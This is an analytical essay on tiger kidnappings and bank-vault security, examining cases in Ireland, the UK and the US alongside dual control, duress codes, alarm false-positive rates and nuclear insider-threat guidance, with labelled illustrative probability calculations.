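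A jury convicted Benanti of one completed armed bank extortion and two attempts, the same office announced in *Michael Anthony Benanti Sentenced to Serve Four Consecutive Life Sentences* (2017). Those counts appear to match the three Tennessee cases. If so, only one of the three produced any money, and including the New Britain attempt brings the total to one success in four. Witham admitted the New Britain attempt in his guilty plea, according to *One Of Two Individuals Charged In Serial Armed Bank Extortion Scheme* (2016).

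The prosecutors did not explain in their announcements why the others failed. A second keyholder may have refused, a lock may have held, or somebody may have raised the alarm. Knowing the reason would be very useful, because each would call for a quite different defence.

### What separates success from failure

Press and court accounts usually record whom a gang coerced, but much less often how many people were needed to open the locks. The second column below therefore lists the people the gang coerced, who may be fewer than the keyholders.

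| Case | People coerced | Hostages and time held | When police knew | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securitas, Tonbridge, 2006 | Depot manager; night staff at gunpoint | Manager's wife and child, overnight | Apparently after the gang left | £53 million; £21 million recovered | Hostages left in cages; long sentences for five men |
| Bank of Ireland, College Green, 2009 | One junior employee; colleagues threatened through him | Partner, her mother and nephew, overnight and into the morning | At least 10 minutes after the cash left | €7.66 million; at least €1.74 million recovered | Hostages freed themselves; two men jailed for handling the cash |
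| National Irish Bank, Killester | One employee; managers complied | Mother and two sisters, about 14 hours | Over an hour after the handover | About €270,000 | Two hostages raised the alarm; gang escaped that day |
| Ulster Bank, Kimmage | One official; manager informed | Partner, five and a half hours | Before the cash left | None; over €100,000 recovered | Hostage freed without serious injury; one arrest that day |
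| Achieve Financial, New Britain, 2015 | One executive | The executive and his mother | Not stated by prosecutors | None | Witham pleaded guilty; Benanti jailed for life over the series |

The clearest difference among the Irish cases is when police were told. In Kimmage, the bank told them before the cash left and lost nothing. In Killester, College Green and Inchicore, police heard late and the gang got away with all or most of the money. It is easy to see how an early call could prevent a loss, so further examples are less necessary than they would be for a bare correlation. But the comparison includes only one early call, and Kimmage could have ended differently if officers had lost sight of the car or the gang had spotted them.

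An early alarm also helps only if the person who receives it acts. An Irish postmistress who sued the post office said she rang its hostage helpline when she heard armed robbers in her home, and that somebody then rang her mobile to check whether the alarm was genuine. The post office denied her claims and the case settled, according to Waterford News' *Postmistress who was victim of tiger kidnapping settles court action*. If she was right, the robbers could have learned from that call that she had raised the alarm.

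It is best for police to learn of a plot before the gang takes a hostage. In October 2009, police work rather than anything the bank had installed stopped a plot against two Northern Bank officials, a mother and daughter. Officers followed several cars from Belfast to Magherafelt and took up positions around the women's home. Three men, including the daughter's boyfriend, later admitted their part, according to Highland Radio's *Three men given lengthy prison sentences for Magherafelt tiger kidnapping* (2011).

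No hostage died in any of the five cases, whether or not the police knew. This is mildly encouraging for people deciding whether to call the police, but five cases can't show whether calling is safe. Hostage deaths are rare, so five cases would probably include none even if calling the police made a death much more likely.

The size of the loss seems to depend mostly on how much cash the coerced person could reach. The branch robberies cost a few hundred thousand euros at most, while the cash centres and the depot lost millions. This pattern supports Ahern's limit on access to cash, which would reduce the loss without relying on staff to be brave.

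Catching the robbers afterwards is a weaker protection. Gardaí found the €1.74 million from College Green within hours, but they relied on confidential information, as Kent's detectives relied on a tip-off. Catching robbers can also take a long time. In March 2005 a gang held the wife and two sons of a Dublin security worker, Paul Richardson, and forced him to hand over almost €2.3 million during his rounds, according to 98FM's *Blanchardstown man jailed for tiger kidnap*. Newstalk's *Four men jailed for their roles in tiger kidnapping* reports combined sentences of 53 years, after what the family called a 13-year ordeal.

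These cases are also a poor sample. Securitas and College Green are famous because the gangs took so much, and Kimmage made the news partly because the police were pleased with it. An attempt that failed because a cashier refused to open a safe might get only a brief mention in a local paper.

### Why the counts are unreliable

A proper count of attempts and successes would help, but the available figures differ widely even on how common the crime is. Breen's *Huge increase in robberies* gives 37 tiger kidnappings in Northern Ireland in 2003 and around 45 in 2004. In the Republic of Ireland, the minister's answer of March 2010 lists only one in 2005 and two in 2006, and even the later, higher Irish count peaked at eight in a year.

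Northern Ireland has the smaller population, so the gap is very large. Some of it is probably real, since the Independent Monitoring Commission blamed the Provisional IRA for a series of abductions and robberies there in 2004, the largest of which was the Northern Bank robbery. But the figures also cover different things. Breen uses "tiger kidnapping" for any case in which a gang holds a hostage while a relative is made to help with a theft, and her examples include a tobacco warehouse and a post office. The Irish minister was counting attacks on financial institutions. The trade-press figure of 20 cases for the whole United Kingdom in 2006 is less than half of Breen's figure for Northern Ireland two years earlier, which is hard to explain unless the two were compiled differently.

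None of these series is current. Breen's figures stop in 2004 and the Irish ministerial figures stop in November 2013. Neither covers Belgium, which also has a reputation for the crime.

Criminal records make tiger kidnappings harder to count because no single offence matches the term. The man sentenced for Inchicore pleaded guilty to robbery. A jury convicted one of Richardson's kidnappers of robbery and four counts of false imprisonment. Benanti's convictions included extortion, kidnapping and carjacking, and the men caught with the College Green money had handled stolen cash. Searching the records for kidnapping would miss several of these people, and adding up all the charges would count some robberies many times.

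Fake kidnappings make the total even less clear. In 2009 a Permanent TSB employee in Dublin got permission to take €318,000 out of her branch because a man claimed to have kidnapped her partner. The claim was false, according to TheJournal.ie's *Man jailed for four years after stealing €318,000 in bogus kidnapping*. Whether the case belongs in the total depends on whether the count includes alleged hostages.

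Sometimes the employee is part of the plot. The Irish Times' *Eight-year term over 'tiger' kidnap* describes a former cash-van worker who staged a kidnapping in January 2007 to try to steal €1.25 million, although his two housemates were really bound and threatened. Breen recounts a 1996 robbery of £1 million in Belfast in which a guard said that gunmen had taken over his home. A court heard that he had left the front door open for them, and he went to prison for 15 years. Until the trial, both cases would have looked like ordinary tiger kidnappings in the figures.

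Other cases never reach the figures. The bank officials' union said in 2003 that some had gone unreported in the media. Killester might also have been missing from the police count if reporting it had been left to the bank, since gardaí learned of it from the hostages. Failed attempts can go uncounted too, because if a gang gives up at the front door, the incident may be reported only as an attempted burglary. Leaving out failures makes coercion look more effective than it is, while leaving out robberies where the bank covers the loss without reporting it makes coercion look less effective, and nobody knows which group is larger.

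## Why does a second keyholder stop bribery better than coercion?

A second keyholder protects a vault only if that person is honest and free to refuse. One honest keyholder is enough to defeat bribery, because anyone offered a bribe can turn it down. Coercion removes that freedom, so it can work even on two keyholders who would never take a bribe.

A briber usually can't tell which keyholders are willing to steal, and a wrong guess is dangerous because someone who refuses the money has good reason to report the offer. A gang with hostages doesn't need willing keyholders, and a person who would have reported a bribe now has a strong reason to keep quiet.

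### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each keyholder would accept a bribe with probability 0.01 and, if coerced, would comply without raising an alarm with probability 0.9. If each person decides independently, the chance that everyone goes along is the individual probability raised to the power of the number of keyholders.

| Keyholders needed | All accept a bribe | All comply under coercion | At least one coerced person does not comply quietly |
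|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The second keyholder makes bribery a hundred times less likely to succeed, but cuts coercion's chance of success by only a tenth. The bank would need 44 keyholders to reduce coercion's chance of success to 1 in 100, which is bribery's chance with a single keyholder.

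The result depends heavily on the 0.9 chance that a coerced person complies quietly. If that chance were only 0.5, the gang's chance of success would fall to 0.25 with two keyholders and 0.03 with five. A second keyholder therefore helps more at a bank where staff can raise an alarm safely.

Nobody knows the real figure, but there is some reason to think it is high. For the RAND Corporation report *Major Crimes as Analogs to Potential Threats to Nuclear Facilities and Programs*, Reinstedt and Westbury (1980) examined 121 sophisticated or high-value crimes. They found that crimes using deception or coercion were "very successful", and that the coerced employees usually had authority and access. However, they took much of their information from newspapers and journals, which probably cover large successful robberies more fully than failed ones.

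### When one keyholder's choice affects the other's

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the keyholders decide independently, and two people coerced by the same gang do not. At the Northern Bank, either man would have endangered the other's family as well as his own by ringing the helpline.

Suppose each keyholder still complies 90 per cent of the time. The chance that both comply is then between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on how closely their choices match. If they always decide alike, it is 90 per cent, and adding a second keyholder, or even a third or a fifth, gives no extra protection. The true figure could even be above 90 per cent, because each keyholder now has more lives to consider and may be less willing to take a risk.

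Two coerced colleagues could also talk to each other and agree to call the police, a decision that would be harder to make alone. The two Northern Bank employees had most of a working day to do this but did not.

If the gang instead coerces only one keyholder and relies on that person to get the other to cooperate, the second keyholder is much freer to ring the police, as the bank did in the Kimmage robbery. The managers in Killester were just as free to do so, but they paid and kept quiet.

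The chances of bribing each keyholder are not independent either, because people who steal together often know each other already. *Insider Crime*, a later RAND study (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), covers 62 crimes by employees against their employers. In 32 of them, employees worked with outsiders, and in 19 of those 32 the participants had known each other before they planned the crime. One group consisted of an employee, her brother, his girlfriend and the girlfriend's husband. In eight of the 32, more than one employee took part.

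A crooked keyholder will therefore probably approach a friend rather than a random colleague. Suppose the friend says yes one time in five instead of one time in a hundred. The chance of corrupting both is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. This is twenty times the figure in the table, but still only a fifth of the chance with one keyholder.

Older American data also suggest that strict controls push thieves to recruit help. *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, a 1980 study by Mullen, Davidson and Jones for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined 115 cases of theft or sabotage by insiders. Conspiracies made up 18 of the 45 cases (40 per cent) at places with strong safeguards and 16 of the 70 (23 per cent) at places with weak ones. One would expect this difference if strong safeguards stop people who act alone. But the numbers are small, and the study's definition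 of conspiracy could include one employee working with outsiders, so the 18 cases may not all have involved two insiders.

Laboratory experiments give dual control only limited support. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had participants play a bribery game in which two people had to decide together whether to offer a bribe. Requiring a joint decision made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Some other experiments have found more corruption with two decision-makers than with one, perhaps because partners persuade each other to set aside their scruples. These games differ greatly from dual control at a bank. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, for example, put the second person on the side offering the bribe, whereas a bank puts the second person on the side receiving it. Still, the results are a reason not to take the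 1 in 10,000 figure literally.

### Any two out of five

Many organisations use a more flexible form of dual control called k-of-n approval, in which any k of n authorised people must approve an action. A vault that needs both of its two keyholders has a 2-of-2 rule. If five employees hold keys and any two can open the vault, the rule is 2-of-5. Shared cryptographic keys can work the same way. The spare keyholders ensure that the bank can still open the vault when somebody is ill or on holiday.

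Spare keyholders also take away each person's veto. Under a 2-of-2 rule, one refusal keeps the vault shut. Under a 2-of-5 rule, four people have to refuse, because any two of the five are enough to open it. (In general, the number of refusals needed is n − k + 1.)

Requiring more keyholders makes both bribery and coercion harder. A briber needs more keyholders willing to steal. A gang needs more hostages, more people to guard them and more places to keep them, and each extra person it coerces might raise the alarm. In the table, the chance that someone fails to comply quietly rises from 19 per cent with two keyholders to 41 per cent with five.

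Raising n without raising k has the opposite effect. Suppose again that each keyholder has a 0.01 chance of being corrupt. With five keyholders, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.001, roughly ten times the chance for a fixed pair, because five people make ten possible pairs. The briber still has to find those two without alerting the other three, so he may gain less in practice.

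Adding keyholders helps a gang that takes hostages more reliably than one that offers bribes. The hostage-takers need only two households whether the bank has two keyholders or 20, and they don't need to find out who is dishonest. Some homes are less well protected than others, and some people are more easily frightened. If a bank adds three keyholders to an existing pair, the two who are easiest to coerce among the five are at least as easy to coerce as the original two. The bank also has three more families to protect.

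A bank can remove much of this advantage by concealing who the keyholders are. Suppose it has a pool of ten trained keyholders, but only two of them can open the vault on a given night. Ten people make 45 possible pairs, so a gang that knew the pool but not the rota would have a 1 in 45 chance of guessing the right pair. This is much safer than giving all ten a working key, because then any pair could open the vault.

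However, the secrecy is hard to keep. The Northern Bank changed its keyholders, but its rota hung where dozens of people could read it. A rota protects staff better if the bank draws it up late, shows it to very few people and doesn't tell the keyholders who their partners are until they meet. Somebody still has to decide who is on duty, and that person becomes a target for coercion. Rotation also spreads the risk over more families, and some of them might object.

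### What dual control still does against a gang

The table understates the case for dual control because it covers only what the keyholders do. The gang can also fail because a neighbour notices something, a member talks or a relative confronts the robbers, as in the failed West Dublin kidnapping of 2006.

Suppose each household the gang holds carries a further 0.1 chance that the robbery fails for reasons other than the keyholder's actions. The gang's chance of success is then 0.81 with one keyholder, 0.66 with two and 0.35 with five. These figures are invented too, but they show that extra keyholders can make the robbery less likely to succeed even if all of them are equally frightened.

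The extra work of coercing a second keyholder may deter gangs more than the added risk of making a mistake. One former police commander estimated that the Northern Bank gang used at least four people to guard each family. At that rate, coercing all five keyholders under a 5-of-5 rule would require at least 20 guards, plus people to drive the van and collect the money. Few criminal groups have that many trusted members. Benanti and Witham, the two men behind the American series, would have struggled to hold even two households at once. So dual control probably stops many small groups from trying, but a large and disciplined organisation can still get past it.

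But each attempt that goes ahead may involve more hostages. If a bank moves from one keyholder to two and attempts fall by less than half, gangs that coerce every keyholder will take more households hostage than before, even if they steal less money. A bank that measures its security only by its losses would miss this increase.

### How nuclear security treats the problem

Nuclear sites have relied on two-person rules for decades and have much more to lose than a bank. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for the people who run such sites, draws its lessons from failures in other fields and uses the Northern Bank robbery as an example twice.

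Bunn and Sagan warned against relying on background checks, because no amount of vetting or monitoring "can prevent insiders from acting to protect their families". They added that terrorists could threaten insiders' families to obtain nuclear material.

They then used the robbery as an example of an insider conspiracy, alongside the assassination of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, by two of her guards. They described the bank employees as "two trusted, senior insiders", but Chris Ward was a junior employee. A gang needs someone with access, whatever that person's rank.

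The word "conspiracy" also fits the bank employees badly, since neither of them wanted the robbery. For a vault designer, though, it matters more that two authorised people acted together, since their reason hardly affects what they were able to do. Bunn and Sagan recommended that nuclear sites have, where possible, substantial protection against a small group of insiders working together. Such protection also works against a coerced pair if it limits what any two people can do, but not if it relies on good pay, loyalty or the fear of prison, because a parent whose child is a hostage will probably ignore all three.

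Many specialists seem to have given little thought to groups of insiders. Bunn and Sagan cited a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a threat from multiple insiders as highly credible and only a few rated it as somewhat credible. But they also said that insider conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in Hoffman and colleagues' database. The true share may be higher, because the 10 per cent appears to cover only employees who conspired among themselves. Adding the eight cases in which several employees worked with outsiders would bring the total to more than a fifth.

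Almost none of this evidence is about coercion, though, because studies of insider crime mostly cover people who chose to commit it. Hoffman and colleagues could identify a motive for 34 of the employees who worked with outsiders, and all 34 acted in their own interest, though two also had ideological reasons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes non-binding guidance for governments and nuclear operators, used to define an insider as an adversary, and an adversary as someone who attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan objected that people can cause serious harm without malice. They were mainly thinking of employees with terrible judgement, but their objection also applies to employees who act out of fear.

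The IAEA's revised guidance of 2020, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, defines an insider more broadly, as anyone with authorised access who could commit or help with a criminal or intentional unauthorised act. It lists coercion as a possible motive, along with money, ideology, revenge and ego.

The guidance then divides "insider adversaries" into types, none of which fits a coerced keyholder well. The nearest is the active, non-violent insider, who might steal material or open a door for others. The IAEA expects this person to give up if they are very likely to be identified, and to stop if challenged. This is reasonable for a thief who wants to keep his job and stay out of prison. A coerced keyholder may badly want to be noticed, yet carry on after a challenge because stopping could get a hostage killed, so a guard who identifies them has not ended the threat.

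The agency's advice on screening has a similar gap. The agency tells operators to look for debts, drug dependency and other problems that might let someone coerce an employee. This could identify a person who is open to blackmail, but a gang that takes hostages needs only an employee who cares about somebody, and no employer could sensibly screen for that.

The guidance is more useful on security training, which the IAEA says should encourage staff to report intimidation. The agency says such programmes may reduce the risk of threats to employees and their families.

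The IAEA says the two-person rule requires both people to have a clear view of each other and of the nuclear material, and enough training to recognise an unauthorised act. A colleague's presence alone is not enough. Hoffman and colleagues found ten crimes that employees had committed in front of co-workers without arousing suspicion. The IAEA also warns that pairs become complacent through long friendship, and recommends changing the partners whenever possible. These measures should help against one dishonest employee, but they do little if both people are under threat, since each already knows what the other is doing and why.

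Changing partners also makes it harder to follow another of the agency's recommendations, to keep the number of people with access as small as possible. A small group gives a gang fewer households to choose from, but a larger one makes it harder to predict who will be on duty. The better choice probably depends on whether the site can keep its rota secret.

The IAEA admits that it is difficult to plan for several insiders acting together because there are so many possible combinations. A site with 50 authorised people has 1,225 possible pairs. The IAEA suggests checking the measures that make collusion harder, such as dividing areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider probably can't complete the act alone. To deal with coercion, an operator would have to check whether two or three insiders could complete it together.

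The agency also recommends that staff take no more nuclear material out of locked storage at one time than the work requires. This works like the Irish limit on employees' access to cash, but it protects only the material that staff are working with. If two people can open the store, a gang that coerces both of them can still reach everything inside.

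## Do duress codes and silent alarms help a coerced employee?

In the worked example on bribery and coercion, the result depended heavily on the 0.9 chance that a coerced keyholder complies without raising an alarm. To lower that figure, banks install duress codes and silent alarms, which let an employee obey the gang and call for help in a single action. They probably work better against a robber standing at the keypad than against a gang holding the employee's children in another town, because a parent in that position may decide not to call for help.

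### From the keypad to the police

When an employee enters a duress code, the vault opens as usual while a hidden signal goes to a monitoring centre, which contacts the police. A duress code for a burglar alarm works the same way, but it switches off the alarm instead of opening a door. According to the False Alarm Reduction Association's *FARA Positions Manual* (2019), many alarm companies then report a hostage situation to the police without ringing the customer first.

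The signal is of little use to a hostage unless the response stays hidden too. *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms*, a guide from the police in Louisville, Kentucky, describes a heightened response to such alarms, sometimes with lights and sirens. That may be right for a shopkeeper held at gunpoint, but at a bank it could alert the gang that somebody has signalled. For duress codes to work in hostage cases, a bank therefore has to agree a covert plan with the police in advance. Officers would keep out of sight, try to find the hostages and, if necessary, let the money be taken. Police did much the same in the Kimmage robbery, although the bank had alerted them directly.

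Somebody also has to check that the alarm is genuine without revealing that it was raised. Hardison, a security officer with a military background, recommends a coded phrase that means something else to anyone listening. For example, the monitoring centre might ring about a delivery, and the employee would answer "Thursday" if all was well and "Friday" if not.

### Missed calls and missing words

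The reverse arrangement raises an alarm when an expected signal doesn't arrive. A keyholder might have to ring the monitoring centre before leaving home each morning and use an agreed phrase. If the call doesn't come or lacks the phrase, the centre treats the keyholder as under duress.

A missed call can raise the alarm even if the gang has tied the employee up or taken their phone. Leaving out a phrase is also safer than pressing a button, because the gang has nothing to see and the employee can claim to have forgotten the phrase. But employees who aren't being coerced also forget the phrase, oversleep or lose their phones, which causes false alarms. The alarm also comes only when the next call is due, which could be many hours after the kidnapping.

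Under a check-in scheme, an employee makes a routine call and says an agreed phrase, and a missed call or a missing phrase raises an alarm. A gang that learns about the call can make the employee ring in as usual. The two Northern Bank keyholders, for example, could have made any routine call the bank required, so such a scheme would have raised an alarm only if one of them had chosen to leave out the phrase.

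### Can the gang tell the codes apart?

Duress codes have had surprisingly little academic attention. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords* (2008), set out when they are secure, mainly with internet voting in mind. They made four assumptions about the attacker, which carry over to a gang at a bank:

- The gang knows that duress codes exist and how the system handles them, but not what the employee's codes are.
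- It can watch the employee type a code, or type the code itself.
- It can demand several attempts, with a different code each time.
- It can make the employee write down every code and then pick one at random.

The first assumption is realistic, since the gang that robbed the Securitas depot had an employee who gave it the security procedures.

The simplest scheme gives each person one regular code and one duress code. Whether that is enough depends on what the gang wants. If it wants to avoid a silent alarm, it cannot use both codes, because one of them will raise the alarm. Its best move is to demand both and use one at random, which gives it an even chance of avoiding the alarm. With nine duress codes and one regular code, that chance would fall to one in ten, but the employee would have to remember ten codes. Clark and Hengartner thought that even a 50 per cent risk would probably deter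 most attackers.

A scheme with one normal code and one duress code fails if the gang doesn't mind setting off an alarm and only needs to get the real goods once. For example, a cash machine might issue marked banknotes when a customer enters the duress code. A robber who expects to get away before the police arrive can demand two withdrawals with two different codes. One of them must produce unmarked notes, and he can work out which one later.

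They propose locking the account whenever somebody enters two different valid codes within a set period, and keeping it locked until the robber has had to leave. The duress code alone must not trigger the lock, because the robber could then force the customer to use the regular code by threatening punishment if the account locked.

This scheme has a weakness that would matter at a bank. Suppose an employee opens the vault normally in the morning and a gang coerces them that afternoon, before the set period has run out. If the gang knows about the morning opening and the vault locks, they can tell that the employee has just used the duress code.

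Victims need a different defence against an attacker who can come back repeatedly, such as an abusive partner or an employer who wants to control a worker's vote. The attacker can keep demanding codes until the victim has only the real one left. One solution is to treat every wrong password as a duress signal. The victim then never runs out of duress codes, but anyone who mistypes a password raises an alarm without knowing it.

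Clark and Hengartner proposed a compromise in which the real password is five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is invalid. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives 25,000⁵ possible combinations, or about 73 bits, so an attacker could not easily guess the real one. Clark and Hengartner expected most typing errors to produce a non-word and get an ordinary error message, but they had not tested this. In their picture version, the user clicks on one chosen spot in each of five images, and a click on some other recognisable object, such as the wrong face in a crowd, signals duress.

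Some systems respond to a duress code by showing false data, but an attacker can demand a second login and compare the results. If the results differ and the system has only one set of false data, one of them must be real. The defender therefore needs an almost unlimited supply of convincing fakes, as does the owner of a decoy cryptocurrency wallet. This kind of deception is even harder with a vault because the gang can count the money.

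Two of their warnings apply directly to keyholders. A gang that can't get the regular code may be able to force the employee to reset it, so staff should be able to change codes only in person, somewhere the gang can't reach. The approach also depends on the honesty of the people who run the system, because an accomplice in the monitoring centre could tell the gang which code the employee used.

The gang may not need an accomplice. Clark and Hengartner pointed out that an attacker also wins by convincing the victim that he can tell the codes apart. A gang that already knows an employee's address, shift and colleagues can easily make that bluff, and the employee can't test it without risking a life. Even if the signal stays secret during the robbery, the gang, which knows where the employee lives, may work out afterwards who sent it.

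### When the hostage is somewhere else

When a cashier facing a robber across the counter decides whether to raise a silent alarm, the decision mostly affects their own safety, and any police who respond come to where the danger is. In a tiger kidnapping, a duress signal brings the police to the bank, while the hostage may be in a van or a house 20 miles away. If the gang spots an officer near the vault, that could endanger the hostage, and the employee can't know whether the police have found the right house.

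Invented numbers show how discreet the police would have to be. Suppose a hostage has a 1 per cent chance of serious harm if the employee keeps quiet. A police response that the gang doesn't notice halves the risk, to 0.5 per cent, but one that it does notice raises the risk to 30 per cent. If the gang notices one response in ten, signalling increases the overall risk to about 3.5 per cent:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.45%

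Signalling would be more dangerous than silence unless the police escaped notice about 59 times out of 60. The bank might still want the employee to signal because it would also consider the money it could save and the future robberies it might prevent, but the employee has little reason to consider either.

A code also conveys very little information. The *Alarm Tip Sheet* from Hamilton Police in Ontario recommends ringing the emergency number instead, because police can miss valuable information if they get only a code or a button press. In Kimmage, the official told his manager what had happened, so the police knew to hang back. A duress signal alone might have looked like an armed robbery in progress.

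A bank could issue a separate code to signal that hostages are being held elsewhere. This would help the police choose the right response, but each employee would have to remember a third code, and the gang could ask about that one too.

### Why employees stay silent

Banks have often argued that frightened people won't remember a second code. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) collects several versions of this argument. The Illinois banking regulator thought severe stress would make it hard for many victims to recall even their normal PIN. Bank of America noted that some of its customers' PINs had as many as 12 digits, which would be very hard to enter backwards at gunpoint.

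This is plausible, but it is opinion, and some of it came from banks that would have had to pay for the technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff knew of no study that had carefully considered how victims or offenders would respond to it. Bank employees should also be better at using a duress code than bank customers, because they can practise. In a tiger kidnapping, they often have a whole night to remember the code, though they may spend much of that time thinking about what will happen to their family if they use it.

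Duress codes that are easy to remember have drawbacks. Entering the PIN in reverse doesn't work for the 100 of 10,000 possible four-digit PINs that read the same in both directions, such as 4334. Another common design added one to the last digit of the normal code, so one mistyped digit could call the police. The alarm industry dropped that design because of false alarms, according to *SIAC*, a trade article in Security Sales & Integration.

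Employees' distrust of the response is easier to document. Chris Ward of the Northern Bank remembered the staff helpline but thought his family would be killed if he rang it. The Irish postmistress who did use a hostage helpline described a call back that could have given her away. Employees who heard her account could reasonably conclude that it was safer to keep quiet.

Employees may also worry about how their choice will look afterwards. Police treated both Ward and Shane Travers, the coerced employee at College Green, as suspects for a time. Neither case shows that fear of suspicion stopped anyone from signalling. But an employee who knows about these cases might see some advantage in using a duress code, because the system records when they used it, which would be good evidence that they were acting under threat.

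The same record could count against an employee who was too frightened to use the duress code, since investigators might ask why the employee had entered the normal one. If a bank treated silence as evidence of guilt, it would strengthen the Irish bank union's case against expecting coerced staff to raise the alarm. An employer could reduce the problem by promising in advance that staff may decide whether to signal.

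### How many alarms are real?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank's staff enter codes 50,000 times a year and type the duress code by accident once in every 10,000 entries. The monitoring centre would receive five false alarms a year. Suppose also that the bank has one real hostage case in 20 years, and that the employee uses the code. Over those 20 years, the police would respond to about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real.

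| Assumption | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident per 10,000 entries | 5 | 0.05 | 1% |
| One accident per 100,000 entries | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9% |
| One accident per 10,000 entries; only half of coerced staff signal | 5 | 0.025 | 0.5% |

Even if staff made a tenth as many mistakes, about 10 in 11 alarms would be false, because real coercion is so rare. Any code that people enter thousands of times a year will have this problem to some degree.

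Officers who have answered dozens of mistaken alarms at the same bank will expect another one. The False Alarm Reduction Association warns that false alarms can endanger responders by making them complacent, and Security Sales & Integration calls such complacency potentially deadly. It could also endanger the family held hostage, because an officer who expects a typing error may park outside and walk in to ask whether everything is all right.

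An employee may set off a duress alarm by mistake without knowing it. Hamilton Police's *Alarm Tip Sheet* says many users find out only when the fine arrives. The force's *False Alarm Prevention Tips* adds that commercial customers cannot cancel these alarms, and urges businesses to train new and temporary staff. Fines may make staff more careful, but they could also make someone hesitate in a real emergency.

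The False Alarm Reduction Association, whose members mostly work for public agencies that deal with false alarms, wants alarm companies to limit duress codes to customers who can show "an extreme need". Vault keyholders would probably qualify. The association also recommends that panic buttons sound an audible alarm, and that alarm companies ring the site before asking for police. Both measures would cut false alarms at an ordinary shop, but in a hostage case an audible alarm would be a terrible idea, and a plain call could be nearly as bad. A bank would do better with buttons that are hard to press by accident and a disguised call like the one Hardison describes.

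### What happened when people tried them

In 2009 the US Congress told the FTC to study whether cash machines should let customers call the police secretly. FTC staff looked at emergency PINs, which work like duress codes, and at visible alarm buttons. They found that no cash machine had ever used an emergency PIN. Joseph Zingher, who patented one version in 1998, offered banks in Kansas a free trial, but they turned him down.

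The popular belief that a reversed PIN calls the police was therefore false, and was still false when PolitiFact checked it in *Entering ATM PIN backwards won't call police* (2019). The ATM manufacturer Diebold Nixdorf later told the American broadcaster 10TV that it had not put duress codes on any of its machines and knew of no other manufacturer that had.

In the early 1990s, Wells Fargo fitted alarm buttons to several cash machines in Oakland, California, at the request of the police. In less than six months they produced 500 alarms, all false, and the police asked the bank to remove the buttons. That is a worse record than in the invented example, but anyone walking past could press the Oakland buttons, while only staff would know a vault's duress code. The manufacturer later changed the button to work only after a customer inserted a card, and claimed that this greatly reduced false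 alarms.

Strongsville, Ohio, reported a better result, with two robberies at cash machines before it made the buttons compulsory and none in the next few years. But two robberies are too few to establish a trend, and the law also required cameras and better lighting. The maker advises customers not to press the button until the robber has gone.

The FTC staff concluded that emergency PINs and alarm buttons might not deter crime and might in some cases put customers in more danger, but said their evidence could not settle either point. Some of their objections apply less to bank vaults. A street robber can leave within a minute or two, before police usually arrive, whereas a tiger kidnapping usually lasts hours. Street robbers can also wait until the customer has taken out the cash, but a gang that needs a keyholder has to let that person reach the keypad.

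Some banks may already use duress codes for their own staff. Zingher told the FTC that employees who load cash machines had an emergency code, and a spokesman for the American Bankers Association said some banks might have something similar, according to CU Times' *Inventor Says He Has Answer to Vexing ATM Problem* (2004). Neither gave figures on how often employees used the codes or what happened when they did. The FTC staff could not assess Zingher's claim.

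The US nuclear industry has paid attention to duress alarms for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the technical report *Duress Alarms for Nuclear Fixed-Site Facilities* among its guidance, and it commissioned a separate study from a national laboratory, *Stress and Duress Monitoring at NRC-Licensed Facilities* (Fainberg, 1979). Nuclear sites also had to staff two alarm stations, so that no single act could cut off a call for help. This helps against coercion because a gang that controls the person in one station still has to deal with the other.

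Current federal rules, published in the eCFR, require sites with weapons-usable material to detect and report unauthorised activity in time for a response to stop it. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with performance-based ones (*NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*). If operators have to meet a performance standard for duress alarms, they will need a way to measure how well the alarms work.

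None of this is a good study of outcomes. In 2010, FTC staff looked for one on duress codes at cash machines and found none, and PolitiFact was still relying on their report nine years later. Tiger kidnappings would be even harder to study because there are so few cases. Researchers would need many years of data from several countries to see whether hostages fared better when employees signalled for help.

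Drills could answer some of the smaller questions much sooner. A bank could measure how many employees remember their duress code after six months, how often they enter it by accident, and whether officers can reach the area without a lookout noticing them. Clark and Hengartner asked for user studies of this kind in 2008. Drills can't reproduce the fear of losing a child, so they would probably overstate how many employees would use the code in a real kidnapping.

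## When do time locks and time delays defeat a hostage-taker?

A time lock stays shut until a preset hour, so it protects a bank even if an employee does everything the gang orders, whereas a duress code works only if a frightened employee decides to use it. American lockmakers developed the time lock in the nineteenth century to deal with a crime very like the modern tiger kidnapping, and it stopped at least one gang that was holding a banker's whole family. Its main weakness is that a bank has to open its vault at some point, so a gang can wait until then.

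### Cashiers seized at home

By the 1870s most burglars could no longer break open a good safe in a single night, according to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account. Robbers turned instead to the people who knew the combinations.

The Cabinet's *Souhegan National Bank robbery remembered* (2019) reprints a newspaper report of one such case, from Milford, New Hampshire, in October 1874. Six disguised men entered the home of the bank's cashier, F. T. Sawyer, at about one in the morning. They handcuffed everyone and shut his wife, children and servant in closets. Three stayed to guard the house while the others put a rope around Sawyer's neck and marched him to the post office, where the bank kept duplicate keys.

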